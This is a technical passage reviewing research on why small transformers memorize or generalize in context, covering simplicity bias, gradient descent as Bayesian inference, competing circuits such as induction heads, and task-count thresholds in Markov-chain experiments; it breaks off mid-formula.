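Some of the best evidence for simplicity bias comes from untrained networks. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) repeatedly gave a small network random weights and recorded which function it computed. The network had seven binary inputs and one binary output, so each function can be written as a string of 128 bits, one for each possible input. Every function that appeared frequently had a simple string, as measured by Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is low when a string repeats the same patterns.

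Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, varied the strength of this bias to find out whether it helps networks generalize. They used 10-layer networks in which a wider spread of initial weights weakens the bias. They trained networks with a stronger or weaker bias on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the rest. The networks with the weaker bias did much worse when the target function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex.

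The bias toward simple functions has to be extremely strong to make a difference, because the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2<sup>K</sup>. In the strongly biased networks, the probability of each function fell with K about as fast as the number of functions grew, so simple and complex functions were about equally likely overall. In the other networks, the simplest functions were still about 10<sup>25</sup> times as probable as the average function, but complex functions outnumbered them so heavily that the networks typically learned functions more complex than the target.

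A preprint of this study, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), also reports results for networks trained on two standard image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10. Networks with a weaker bias again generalized worse. This evidence is less direct because the networks were too large for the researchers to calculate the full Bayesian prediction.

These results support giving simpler strategies a higher prior probability, as the rational model does, but they don't support its formula. Mingard and colleagues found that probability falls roughly as 2<sup>−K</sup>, while the rational model needs β to make the penalty less steep. Mingard and colleagues also measure the compressed size of a list of the function's outputs, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues measure that of a program that produces them. Ridge regression has a short program, but a list of its answers would compress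 poorly. The evidence comes from fully connected classifiers, which have no attention and don't learn in context.

### Does gradient descent follow Bayes' rule?

A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every possible setting of the network's weights. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a single setting step by step, using a random batch of data each time to reduce the loss. A solution could therefore have a high posterior probability and still be hard to reach from where training starts.

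Theoretical results show that gradient descent can imitate Bayesian inference, but only under particular conditions. With a constant learning rate, it moves towards an optimum and then bounces around it. According to *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017), the weights it visits approximate a posterior with suitable tuning parameters. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) describes a related noisy process that samples from the posterior at one specific noise level, or temperature. At that level, the process lands in each low-loss region in proportion to its total posterior probability, so it can land in a broad region more often than in a deeper but narrower one.

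The main reply is empirical. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network from different random weights and counted how often training produced each function. They compared these frequencies with the Bayesian posterior, which they estimated with a method that is exact for infinitely wide networks. The two agreed closely across several architectures, datasets and variants of gradient descent, even though the posterior probabilities of different functions varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude. Changing the optimizer or batch size had a smaller effect on the frequencies. They conclude that most of the bias comes from the network's design and that gradient descent adjusts it.

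Wurgaft and colleagues define the prior as the tendency of a particular network and training procedure to produce a predictor, so it can also include some bias from gradient descent. If gradient descent makes simple predictors easier to reach, that counts as part of the prior. The drawback is that the prior then describes whatever training favours, and program length becomes a guess at what that is.

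Neither reply covers timing. Both accounts of transience assume that one solution replaces another when a Bayesian learner would switch. The 2020 study didn't test this, because it compared the functions that networks had found when they first classified every training example correctly. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this gap and propose that some principle of "dynamic internal model selection" governs training. Loss and λ are central to this principle, but its exact form is still unknown.

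## Can competition between circuits explain the switch instead?

Circuit-based explanations attribute memorizing and generalizing to different circuits that training builds at the same time, with no weighing of hypotheses. A circuit is a set of network components that together carry out one computation. Each update strengthens whatever lowers the current loss, so a circuit can keep developing only while there is still error for it to correct. On this view, the generalizing strategy (G) can appear before the memorizing one (M) without being simpler, as long as its circuit forms sooner.

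### How an induction head works

The best-known circuit for generalizing in context is the induction head. Suppose the input is "A 7 B 3 A", where letters stand for images and numbers for their labels. An induction head finds the earlier A and predicts the 7 that followed it. This works even if the network never saw A paired with 7 in training.

The circuit uses attention, the operation that moves information between positions in a transformer. Each position produces three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The better one position's query matches another position's key, the more of the other's value it receives. An induction head uses attention twice:

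1. In the first layer, a "previous-token head" makes each position attend to the one just before it. The position holding the 7 now also contains the information that an A came before it.
2. In the second layer, the query from the final A matches the keys of positions that came after an A, so attention goes to the 7.
3. The second-layer head copies the 7 to the output, which makes 7 the most likely prediction.

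If A has appeared several times with different successors, the head averages over them. In a Markov chain, this average estimates how often each token follows the current one. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* traces the circuit in a network trained on such chains. It does this by replacing the signal on one connection at a time with its average over many inputs and measuring how much the prediction changes.

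The previous-token head and the matching head are of little use without each other, so the loss can stay flat for a long time and then drop suddenly once both start working.

### A race in a one-layer network

*Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) gives the most detailed circuit model. Nguyen and Reddy generated D random items, each with a label of +1 or −1. Every training sequence contained 100 of these item-label pairs, followed by an exact repeat of one of the 100 items, whose label the network had to predict. Each item shared a token with its label, so the network didn't need a previous-token head. One layer of attention is enough to classify from examples in this format, as *Softmax > Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) also shows.

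Nguyen and Reddy's network had one attention layer followed by a feed-forward network. It memorized when D was well below about 10,000 and generalized when D was well above. To explain this, they built a reduced model with two assumptions. The first is that the feed-forward part memorizes labels, the attention part copies them from the context, and the network adds the two outputs. The second is that two numbers describe the copying circuit: how sharply attention focuses on the matching item, a, and how strongly the copied label affects the prediction, v. Early in training, gradient descent changes them according to

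$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{q}{n}\,(e^{a} - k v), \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = \frac{q}{n}\, v\, e^{a}$$

where t is training time, n is the number of pairs in the context, and k is a number between 0 and 1 that changes as the network memorizes. The important quantity is q, the average probability that the feed-forward part gives to the wrong label. It starts at 1/2 and falls towards zero as the network memorizes.

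The variables a and v each grow at a rate that depends on the other, so copying develops very slowly at first and then speeds up sharply. Both rates are proportional to q, so memorization slows copying by removing the error that drives it. At first, copying barely affects the output, so it doesn't slow memorization.

Solving the equations approximately gives the condition for copying to have formed by time t:

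$$2\int_0^{t} q\,dt' \;\approx\; n\sqrt{2\pi}\;e^{-a_0}$$

Here a<sub>0</sub> is the starting value of a. The right side is the amount of error signal that the copying circuit needs, which doesn't depend on D. With 100 pairs in the context and a<sub>0</sub> at zero, this amount is about 251 in the model's units of time. The left side is the error signal received so far. It keeps growing when the supply of pairs is unlimited, because q stays at 1/2, but levels off when the set is fixed, because q falls to zero.

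Nguyen and Reddy had no theory that predicted the height of this ceiling, so they measured it by training feed-forward networks by themselves on 500 to 50,000 pairs. The ceiling grew as about D<sup>0.7</sup>. If it is 251 at 10,000 pairs, it is about 154 at 5,000, which is too low for copying ever to form, and about 407 at 20,000, which is more than high enough.

The ceiling was finite at every size Nguyen and Reddy measured, so the feed-forward part could eventually memorize all the pairs. The threshold in this network therefore comes from speed, not a lack of capacity. They don't rule out capacity limits in other networks.

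### Testing the race

Nguyen and Reddy tested the reduced model's predictions on the original transformer. Copying should take longer to form in longer contexts, in proportion to n, which should raise the threshold in proportion to n<sup>1/0.7</sup>, or n<sup>1.43</sup>. The measured exponent was 1.41. The match is impressive because the 0.7 came from separate networks with no attention layer. The median time for copying to form also grew linearly with n, in both this network and a two-layer one.

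The starting weights should matter a lot near the threshold. Lowering a<sub>0</sub> by 0.1 raises the required error signal by about 11% and the threshold by about 15%. Some networks should therefore generalize while others, trained on the same number of pairs, memorize. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks with different random starts on 9,666 pairs. Most either learned to copy fairly early or never did.

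In an ordinary random context, one label is usually slightly more common than the other, and the query's label is more likely to be the common one. Using the context's labels therefore helps a little from the start, which pushes v in the right direction. In another test, Nguyen and Reddy removed this clue by giving every context exactly 50 labels of each kind. The threshold rose greatly, and many networks never learned to copy.

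They also checked the assumption that the two outputs add up. Once copying has formed but before the network has memorized much, the loss should be about e<sup>−v</sup> when the query's match is in the context. When the match is missing, attention goes to another item, whose label is wrong half the time, and the loss should be about v/2. A loss of 0.01 in the first case therefore implies a loss of about 2.3 in the second. The trained networks followed this relationship closely.

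### Why copying fades in this model

After copying has formed, the reduced model's loss is approximately

$$L \approx r\,e^{-v} + \frac{\lambda}{2}v^2$$

The number r measures how much the network has left to memorize, and falls from near 1 towards zero. The second term is a penalty on large weights, with strength λ (not the local learning coefficient). The penalty makes v settle where v·e<sup>v</sup> = r/λ, so v falls as the network memorizes. Without it, v would keep growing and copying would never fade. The table uses λ = 0.001.

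| Left to memorize, r | Copying strength, v | Probability of the correct label from copying alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.25 | 0.995 |
| 0.1 | 3.39 | 0.967 |
| 0.001 | 0.57 | 0.638 |
| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.502 |

Copying fades because it is no longer worth the weights it uses once memory can do the same job. This takes a long time because successful copying leaves little error for the memorizing circuit to learn from. When v is 5.25, memorization is about 190 times slower than it would be without copying.

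In the full transformer, copying faded when Nguyen and Reddy penalized the attention weights more heavily than the feed-forward weights. Heavier penalties made copying fade sooner, and very heavy ones stopped it from forming. This seems to conflict with the 2023 Omniglot experiment, in which penalizing large weights appeared to preserve copying. Nguyen and Reddy point out that a penalty on all weights affects both circuits, so its overall effect is hard to predict.

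### Choosing whichever predictor has the lower loss

A second account of this kind describes the choice between strategies without modelling the circuits. It comes from Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*. (The lead author is Bryan Chan, whereas Stephanie Chan led the earlier Omniglot study.) They combine a predictor that uses only the query, one that uses only the labels in the context, and a gate that chooses between them for each input. The best gate in hindsight uses the in-weight predictor for an input x if

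$$\sum_{t:\,x_t = x} \bigl(\text{loss}_{\text{in-weight}}(t) - \text{loss}_{\text{in-context}}(t)\bigr) < 0$$

It picks the predictor with the lower total loss on that input so far. Chan and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient methods can learn a gate that does nearly as well on average if inputs recur often enough. When almost every sequence is new, as in the experiments on transience, this guarantee is uninformative unless the gate can generalize from one sequence to another.

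The gate's rule is very close to the rational model's loss term. When loss is measured in log probabilities, the difference in total loss between two predictors is the logarithm of the Bayes factor. The rational model also includes a prior that favours the simpler predictor, which Chan and colleagues' account lacks. In their account, the in-context predictor does better early because the in-weight predictor hasn't yet learned the labels.

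The two explanations are less different than they look, because the losses made while learning can act as a complexity penalty. When there are C possible labels, a good in-weight predictor's total excess loss on an item it has seen N<sub>x</sub> times is about

$$\frac{C-1}{2}\,\ln N_x$$

With D items, the total is D times as large. The penalty in Carroll and colleagues' account similarly increases with the number of tasks and the logarithm of the amount of data.

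For example, suppose there are 1,000 items with two possible labels, and the network has seen each item 100 times. Learning the labels has added about 1,000 × ½ × ln 100 = 2,300 units to the total loss. If relying on the context adds an extra 0.023 per prediction, it has added the same total after 100,000 predictions, so the gate would switch at that point. Doubling the number of items would double the number of predictions before the switch, so the delay in this calculation is proportional to D, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues predicted and observed a delay that grows faster than D.

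Chan and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on data with five common classes, which made up 90% of examples, and five rare ones. For comparison, they trained a "memory" network, whose contexts never included the query's class, and a "context" network, whose contexts always did. In the main experiment, the transformer stopped using context as the memory network's error approached the context network's. This happened sooner for common classes, so for a while the transformer used memory for common classes and context for rare ones. When they made the inputs noisier, memory never became as accurate as context, and in-context learning didn't fade.

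These experiments varied the size of the dataset and kept the number of training steps fixed, so they show the effect of more data, not how one network changes during training. The rational model still can't describe the mixed behaviour, in which a network memorizes common classes and generalizes on rare ones, because it gives M the same weight for every input. It would need a separate weight for each prediction, or at least for each group of tasks.

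Chan and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a language model with 1.8 billion parameters, on eight questions about where people live. They then asked the same questions with a prompt stating that the person lived somewhere else. The original model always gave the city in the prompt, but the fine-tuned one sometimes gave the memorized city. Memorized facts can therefore override the context in a real language model, but the experiment is too small to show that the two strategies compete in this way during ordinary training.

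### Strategies that share parts

Nguyen and Reddy assume that the circuits for memorizing and copying are separate. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found that the two circuits can share important parts. They repeated the Omniglot experiment with a two-layer, attention-only network. The data had 12,800 character classes, and each context contained two labelled images, one from the same class as the query.

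The network first learned to copy and then lost the ability, as in the 2023 study. It ended up with a hybrid strategy that Singh and colleagues call context-constrained in-weights learning. The network had memorized which label goes with each character, but could output the label only by finding it in the context and copying it. When the correct label was missing from the context, the network almost never produced it. When the correct label was present but attached to the wrong image, the network chose it over the other label 98.7% of the time.

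Both strategies use the second layer to find a label and copy it, but they differ in the first layer. When the network copies from matching images, each label's position attends to the image before it. In the hybrid strategy, each label's position attends to itself. Singh and colleagues think the first layer then turns the label into a typical image of its class, which the second layer can compare with the query, but they couldn't verify this directly.

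To show that the second layer is shared, they gave earlier versions of the network the second layer from the end of training. These versions still behaved as they originally had, except at the very start of training. When they froze the first layer at some point in training, the network's behaviour stopped changing. The switch from copying to the hybrid therefore happens almost entirely in the first layer.

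### How the hybrid helps copying to form

Singh and colleagues then asked whether sharing the second layer helps copying to form. They trained a network on data where labels changed from one context to the next, so only copying could work. The network made little progress for a long time, but it learned to copy quickly when it started with the second layer of a network that had already learned the hybrid.

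That second layer might have been useful only because its network had once learned to copy. So they trained another network on data that only the hybrid could solve and took second layers from different stages of its training. Layers taken after about 10 million to 32 million sequences allowed a new network to learn copying, but earlier and later ones didn't. This shows that learning the hybrid can produce parts that copying needs.

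It is less certain that this is why copying appears in ordinary training. There, the network was already copying by about 3 million sequences, before the useful period in the hybrid-only run began. However, the two runs used different data, so they may have developed at different speeds. The help also goes mainly from the hybrid to copying. When the researchers blocked the attention pattern that copying needs, the hybrid still formed at about the usual time.

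Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition" and describe it with a toy model. Vectors **b** and **c** stand for the shared parts, **a** for the part that only copying uses, and **d** for the part that only the hybrid uses. If E<sub>copy</sub> and E<sub>hybrid</sub> measure how far each complete circuit is from its target, the loss is

$$L = (E_{\text{copy}} + \mu)\,E_{\text{hybrid}} + \kappa\,|\mathbf{a}|^2\,|\mathbf{d}|^2$$

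Either circuit can lower the loss, but if μ is above zero, only the hybrid can bring it to zero. The last term, whose strength is κ, penalizes keeping both **a** and **d**. The researchers gave **d** 160 dimensions and each of the other vectors 20, which made the hybrid slower to learn. In simulations, copying formed first and then disappeared as the hybrid took over, but when μ was zero, copying stayed.

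This suggested a way to make copying last. Copying normally requires matching two different images of the same character, which makes it slightly less reliable than remembering the character's label. Singh and colleagues made the matching image in the context identical to the query, and copying persisted to the end of training. It also showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer network like the one from 2023. However, copying fades so slowly in networks of that size that even the ordinary run hadn't completely lost it.

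### What each side can say against the other

Wurgaft and colleagues argue that induction heads can't explain transience in general, because transience also occurs in one-layer networks trained on balls and urns, which never form induction heads. This is a good objection to explanations based on induction heads, but it doesn't rule out competition between other circuits. Nguyen and Reddy's network doesn't have a two-layer induction head either. Predicting balls from an urn also requires a circuit, one that averages over the sequence and turns the result into probabilities.

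Because the rational model ignores mechanisms, the same equation applies to urn, regression and classification tasks, with different fitted parameters. A circuit theory needs new equations for each kind of task, or at least a new argument that the old ones apply.

Wurgaft and colleagues also say that Nguyen and Reddy's analysis assumes the competition that the rational model explains, which is only partly fair. Nguyen and Reddy do assume that the network has one circuit for memorizing and another for copying, but the rational model also starts with two chosen predictors. The competition follows from their equations, because each circuit removes error that the other could have learned from. However, Nguyen and Reddy can't derive why the ceiling on the error signal grows as D<sup>0.7</sup>.

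The findings about shared parts raise a problem for the rational model. Its posterior odds depend only on the loss and complexity of each complete predictor, not on how many parts M and G share. Yet in Singh and colleagues' experiments, a ready-made shared part led to rapid learning instead of a long delay. Wurgaft and colleagues could reply that their model doesn't cover the period before G has formed. That would be a reasonable defence of the equation, but it would also mean that the equation doesn't explain how G forms.

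The hybrid strategy seems to raise another problem because it uses the context, while Wurgaft and colleagues' M for classification ignores it. This counts against their formula for classification more than against the idea of M, which they define generally as the best predictor for someone who knows the training tasks. In Singh and colleagues' training data, the correct label is always one of the two in the context, so the best predictor would use that fact. The hybrid is much closer to this ideal than pure retrieval is.

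### Which disagreements are real

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from asking different questions. Wurgaft and colleagues ask why networks in several settings move from G to M, and they acknowledge that they don't explain how training produces this change. Nguyen and Reddy ask how the circuits develop in one setting. Reddy is an author of both papers.

The experiment in which copying persisted also fits both views. Using identical images removes the hybrid's advantage in accuracy, which in the rational model leaves no evidence against the simpler strategy. The toy model has a similar trade-off. The constant μ acts like the difference in loss, and the larger size of **d** acts like extra complexity, although here complexity slows learning rather than lowering a prior probability.

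Nguyen and Reddy's task is harder to reconcile with the rational model. The query is an exact copy of an item in the context, so perfect copying and perfect memory are both always correct. ΔL, the difference in average loss between G and M, is therefore zero, and the odds should stay at the prior odds, which favour G whenever M is more complex. Yet networks trained on several thousand pairs memorized them and never learned to copy. The race explains this easily, because memorization removed the error before copying could form. In Wurgaft and colleagues' version of the task, noise in the items gives M a lower loss, so their experiments don't test this case.

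The test with equal numbers of each label supports the same conclusion. Balancing the labels makes copying neither less accurate nor more complex, so the rational model gives no reason for the threshold to change. But the threshold rose greatly in the experiment, because the network had lost the weak clue that normally gets copying started. An explanation based only on the finished strategies will miss effects that depend on how easily training can reach those strategies.

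The views also make different predictions for networks near the threshold. Under the rational model, these networks should blend M and G, and all those with the same D and training time should have about the same blend. Nguyen and Reddy predict that some will generalize and others will memorize, depending on their starting weights, and they observed this split. Averaging over many networks could hide the difference, so a good test would report each network's relative distance separately.

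Singh and colleagues also found that copying appeared, faded and then came back when they added feed-forward layers and used only five images per class. The rational model can't produce this return as long as its evidence term keeps growing in M's favour. Nguyen and Reddy's equations don't obviously predict it either, because in their model copying weakens as the network memorizes more.

The clearest remaining test is to train networks on noisy items with no weight penalty. In Nguyen and Reddy's reduced model, copying fades only if the weights it uses are penalized. In the rational model, it fades without a penalty as long as M has the lower loss, which it would on noisy items. If copying still faded in this test, M's lower loss would be enough to explain the switch. If copying persisted however long training continued, the weight penalty would be the better explanation.

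## How many training tasks are too many to memorize, and why?

Small transformers trained on more than about 94 Markov chains generalize before they memorize, and those trained on more than several thousand may never memorize at all. The lower threshold seems to depend on how quickly the network learns each strategy, and the upper one on how many chains it can store and retrieve. The upper threshold is the bigger problem for the rational model, which predicts that the network always ends up memorizing.

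### Four strategies for one task

A Markov chain's transition matrix gives the probability of each next state given the current one. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, drew between 4 and 2,048 random matrices with 10 states each. They trained a 2-layer transformer to predict the next state in sequences from these chains. Gibson, Cui and Reddy repeated the experiment in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* and traced the circuits involved.

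The network can memorize or generalize, and it can do either by counting single states or by counting pairs of neighbouring states. G<sub>1</sub> and M<sub>1</sub> use single states, while G<sub>2</sub> and M<sub>2</sub> use pairs. G<sub>1</sub> is the same as G for balls and urns, with states in place of ball types. G<sub>2</sub> applies the same rule only to the states that have followed the current one. If the current state is i, it gives state j the probability

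$$G_2(j \mid i) = \frac{n_{ij} + 1}{n_i + C}$$

where C is the number of states, n<sub>ij</sub> is how often j has followed i, and n<sub>i</sub> is how often any state has followed i. The memorizing strategies average the D stored matrices, as M does. M<sub>1</sub> judges how likely each matrix is from how often its chain visits each state in the long run, and M<sub>2</sub> from the transitions.

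Suppose there are two states, A and B, and two training chains. One chain switches state with probability 0.9 at each step, and the other stays in the same state with probability 0.9. The context is ABABAB.

| Strategy | Basis for the prediction | Probability that A comes next |
|---|---|---|
| G<sub>1</sub> | A makes up half of the context | (3 + 1)/(6 + 2) = 0.50 |
| M<sub>1</sub> | Both chains visit A half the time, so they remain equally likely | 0.50 |
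| G<sub>2</sub> | A has followed B both times | (2 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 0.75 |
| M<sub>2</sub> | Five switches favour the switching chain by about 59,000 to 1 | 0.90 |

Only the current state affects the next one, so M<sub>2</sub> predicts best on the training chains and G<sub>2</sub> on new ones. They correspond to M and G in the other experiments.

Park and colleagues used two tests to distinguish the strategies. They shuffled the context, which worsens predictions only if the network uses pairs of consecutive states. They also gave the network a new chain and checked whether its predictions were closer to the training transition matrices than to a fresh random set of the same size.

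They then fitted the best blend of the four strategies at each stage of training, using only sequences from the training chains. The fit was almost perfect, and the same blend weights also predicted how the network's error on new chains fell and then rose. This somewhat supports the rational model's assumption that the blend weights don't depend on the context, but it isn't a strict test because it compares average errors instead of individual predictions.

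### The order in which they appear

Early in training, the networks in Gibson and colleagues' experiments were closest to G<sub>1</sub>. What followed depended on the number of chains:

| Number of chains | Order of strategies |
|---|---|
| Low | G<sub>1</sub>, then M<sub>1</sub>, then gradually M<sub>2</sub> |
| Intermediate | G<sub>1</sub>, then abruptly G<sub>2</sub>, then slowly M<sub>2</sub> |
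| High | G<sub>1</sub>, then abruptly G<sub>2</sub>, which lasts |

Park and colleagues describe networks trained on an intermediate number of chains as closer to memorizing at first. The two accounts are hard to tell apart this early, because G<sub>1</sub> and M<sub>1</sub> both give every state almost the same probability when there are many chains.

The rational model has only one memorizing and one generalizing strategy. Wurgaft and colleagues expect an extension to all four to be "straightforward", but they did not carry it out. The natural version would give each strategy Q a weight based on its own loss and complexity:

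$$P(Q \mid S) \propto \exp\bigl(-E\,L_Q - \ln 2 \cdot K_Q^{\beta}\bigr), \qquad E = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here E is the amount of evidence, which grows during training. Suppose, for example, that G<sub>2</sub>'s loss is 0.5 lower than G<sub>1</sub>'s and its complexity penalty is 10 higher, and that M<sub>2</sub>'s loss is 0.6 lower than G<sub>1</sub>'s and its penalty is D/4 higher. G<sub>2</sub> then overtakes G<sub>1</sub> when E reaches 10/0.5 = 20, whatever the number of chains.

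With 32 chains, M<sub>2</sub> has a penalty of 8 and overtakes G<sub>1</sub> at 8/0.6, or about 13, so G<sub>2</sub> never leads. With 128 chains, M<sub>2</sub>'s penalty is 32. G<sub>2</sub> takes the lead at 20, and M<sub>2</sub> overtakes it only at (32 − 10)/(0.6 − 0.5) = 220. G<sub>2</sub> leads at some point only if there are more than 48 chains.

The extended model would therefore have a lower threshold even without a race between circuits. Cagnetta and Christensen likewise derive a number of tasks above which an ideal Bayesian learner reaches the general solution first. The extended model would also explain Gibson and colleagues' finding that G<sub>2</sub> appears at about the same time for every D above the threshold.

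As with copying in the classification task, however, program length poorly predicts how long G<sub>2</sub> should take. Counting pairs takes only slightly more code than counting single states, but the networks stayed at G<sub>1</sub> for a long time before forming the induction head they needed to count pairs. When Park and colleagues made each token encode a whole transition, the network could count pairs without a complex attention circuit, and the M<sub>1</sub> phase disappeared. This fits a trade-off between loss and complexity if complexity means how difficult something is for a transformer.

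### The lower threshold

Gibson and colleagues counted a network as having reached G<sub>2</sub> if a measure of induction-head attention passed a set level within 10,000 steps. By this test, the threshold was about 94 chains. This threshold can't be a storage limit, because networks trained on somewhat more chains also memorize them, but later in training.

They explain the threshold with a gating argument. Suppose the network's prediction is a blend of the outputs of two circuits, one generalizing and one memorizing:

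$$\hat{P} = w\,P_G + (1 - w)\,P_M$$

Each update raises the gate w if the generalizing circuit gave the actual next state a higher probability than the memorizing circuit did, and lowers it otherwise. The gate also affects how fast each circuit learns, because it scales the generalizing circuit's gradient by w and the memorizing circuit's by 1 − w. If w has fallen to 0.1, the generalizing circuit receives a ninth as much gradient as the memorizing circuit, other things being equal. A small early lead can therefore determine which circuit dominates, even if the other would have been better in the end.

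Memorization slows as the number of chains, D, grows, while G<sub>2</sub> forms on a fixed schedule. A simplified network suggests what sets this schedule. In random chains, the next state is slightly more likely than chance to be the one before the current state, so attending to the previous state is a little useful even before the rest of the induction head exists. A similar weak clue favours the matching step. Both clues come from the distribution of chains, so they don't depend on D. The theory also predicts how the delay before G<sub>2</sub> forms grows with sequence length, but this prediction failed for networks with rotary position encoding, which the main network uses.

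Three experiments support the race explanation. In the first, Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on about 94 chains, varying only the random seed. Some networks soon reached G<sub>2</sub>, while others still hadn't after 50,000 steps.

In the second, they slowed the learning of the generalizing circuit by multiplying the gradient for attention to the previous state by 0.1. Unlike M<sub>1</sub>, G<sub>2</sub> needs this attention. The threshold roughly doubled, even though they trained these networks ten times as long to allow for slower learning.

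In the third, they sped up memorization by giving the second feed-forward layer a learned label for the true chain, and the threshold rose about tenfold.

The slowed circuit is better evidence against the rational model than the labels are. Changing the gradient doesn't change the loss or program length of any strategy, so a model that measures complexity by program length predicts no shift in the threshold. The labels make memorizing simpler and more accurate, because a network that receives the chain's identity doesn't have to infer it. The rational model would therefore also predict a higher threshold with labels, even if not by a factor of ten.

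The same ambiguity affects Park and colleagues' finding that G<sub>2</sub> needed 16 times as many chains to appear in a network 4 times as wide. They conclude that wider networks memorize sooner, since extra width shouldn't make G<sub>2</sub> harder to implement. But the wider network also has about 16 times as many weights, so it has more room for the matrices.

It may also be better to count the probabilities a model must memorize than the number of tasks. In the experiment with ten-state chains, the error on new chains dropped sharply at about 64 training chains. With two-state chains, G<sub>2</sub> almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains. A ten-state matrix has 90 free probabilities and a two-state matrix has 2, so 64 of the large matrices hold 5,760 numbers, more than the 4,096 in 2,048 of the small ones.

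### How the network memorizes a chain

Gibson and colleagues found that M<sub>2</sub> uses a circuit with three stages:

1. **Encode.** The first attention layer fetches the previous state, and the first feed-forward layer turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector.
2. **Pool.** The second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole context. The result is a task vector, which represents the chain that produced the sequence.
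3. **Decode.** The second feed-forward layer combines the task vector with the current state and outputs the probabilities of the next state.

The encoding has to be nonlinear. If each pair's vector were the sum of one vector for its first state and another for its second, ABABAB and AAABBB would have the same average vector, although they clearly come from different kinds of chain. The feed-forward layer avoids this by giving each pair its own vector.

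To test this account, the researchers ran the network on a sequence from one chain and replaced the task vector with one from a second chain. The network then predicted with the second chain's transition probabilities. The researchers also trained linear decoders on the task vectors. When the number of chains was small enough for the network's width, the decoders could identify the chain better than expected from a vector built to record transition counts. The researchers never found the reverse, so the task vector seems to encode which stored chain is likely, as M<sub>2</sub> requires.

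In the second attention layer, M<sub>2</sub> averages over the whole context, while G<sub>2</sub> attends to earlier occurrences of the current state. With a single attention head in that layer, the network can't fully do both, which may be one reason why memorizing displaces generalizing.

Larger networks may be able to both memorize and generalize. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained 6-layer transformers with two heads per layer on biased dice and on Markov chains, and found that both strategies can coexist in one network. On training tasks, the network's internal state was close to an average of stored task vectors, weighted by their posterior probabilities. On new tasks, the network used nearly perpendicular directions to represent statistics of the context. These directions emerged only with enough training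 tasks. The rational model's fixed weights don't allow this combination.

### The upper threshold

Above the lower threshold, the network reaches G<sub>2</sub> first and may then drift towards M<sub>2</sub>. Gibson and colleagues measured the delay from the appearance of G<sub>2</sub> until the training loss first fell below G<sub>2</sub>'s own loss, which is impossible without some memorization. Apart from an added offset, the delay grew approximately as

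$$\text{delay} \propto \frac{1}{(7{,}000 - D)^2}$$

This term quadruples each time the distance to 7,000 chains halves, so it is four times as large at 5,000 chains as at 3,000, and it quadruples again at 6,000. It becomes infinite at 7,000, so a network trained on more chains than that would keep generalizing no matter how long training lasted.

The value of 7,000 is an extrapolation. Far below the threshold, the formula's value grows slowly, by only a third between 128 and 1,024 chains. The estimate therefore depends mainly on the runs with the most chains, which take the longest to memorize. Gibson and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is hard to detect, because the loss keeps falling slowly and a network might still memorize later.

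A second estimate came from counting the chains each network had memorized. A chain counted as memorized if the network's loss on its sequences was lower than G<sub>2</sub>'s by more than 0.001. This margin was chosen because the scores of networks trained on unlimited chains varied by about that much without any memorization. Networks trained on more than about 256 chains memorized only some of them. The share memorized fell roughly in a straight line, which would reach zero at about 5,000 chains.

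A limit in the thousands is plausible for a network of this size. By a rough count from its dimensions, the network has about 91,000 weights, while 7,000 matrices contain 630,000 free probabilities, about seven per weight.

But a storage limit alone would not reduce the share to zero. A network with room for 1,000 chains could memorize 1,000 out of 5,000 and use G<sub>2</sub> for the rest. If the straight line starts at 100% and continues to zero, the network would memorize about 1,300 chains out of 2,500 but none out of 5,000. Something besides storage must then make memorization fail. The network may be unable to tell so many chains apart, or each chain may be too rare in training to be worth memorizing.

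To locate the bottleneck, Gibson and colleagues built a minimal version of the memorizing circuit without attention. The model passes the pairs directly to one feed-forward network, averages the outputs, and decodes the average with a second feed-forward network. It can't form an induction head. The researchers looked for the largest number of chains at which this model still had a lower training loss than G<sub>2</sub>.

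Adding a layer to the encoder had almost no effect on how many chains the model could memorize, but removing one of the decoder's two hidden layers cut the limit by about a factor of ten, from thousands to hundreds. The limit also grew roughly exponentially with the size of the task vector, as long as the vector had fewer dimensions than the 100 entries in a transition matrix. The paper concludes that the main difficulty is turning a task vector into the right transition probabilities, not working out which chain produced the sequence.

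This evidence doesn't fully separate how much a decoder can store from how fast it learns. The search allowed 400,000 training steps for each setting, so a decoder that could store more chains but learned them slowly would appear to have reached its limit. The standard minimal model also had two hidden layers in its decoder, whereas the full transformer has one, so the minimal model's limits are better evidence of which parts matter than of where the transformer's threshold lies.

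### A threshold without any training time

A network can still have a threshold even if it has no competing circuits and can't store individual tasks. In *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024) solved the regression task for a single layer of linear attention. This simplified form of attention omits the normalization step that lets a transformer concentrate attention on a few positions. After some further simplification, training such a layer amounts to ridge regression on a fixed dataset, which has an explicit solution.

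They measured the gap between the error on new tasks and the error on training tasks. If the vectors have d dimensions, and d is large, the gap for very long contexts and very large datasets is

$$\text{gap} = \begin{cases} \left(1 - \dfrac{D}{d}\right)\left(1 + \dfrac{\sigma^2}{1+\sigma^2}\,c\right) & \text{if } D < d \\[2ex] 0 & \text{if } D > d \end{cases}$$

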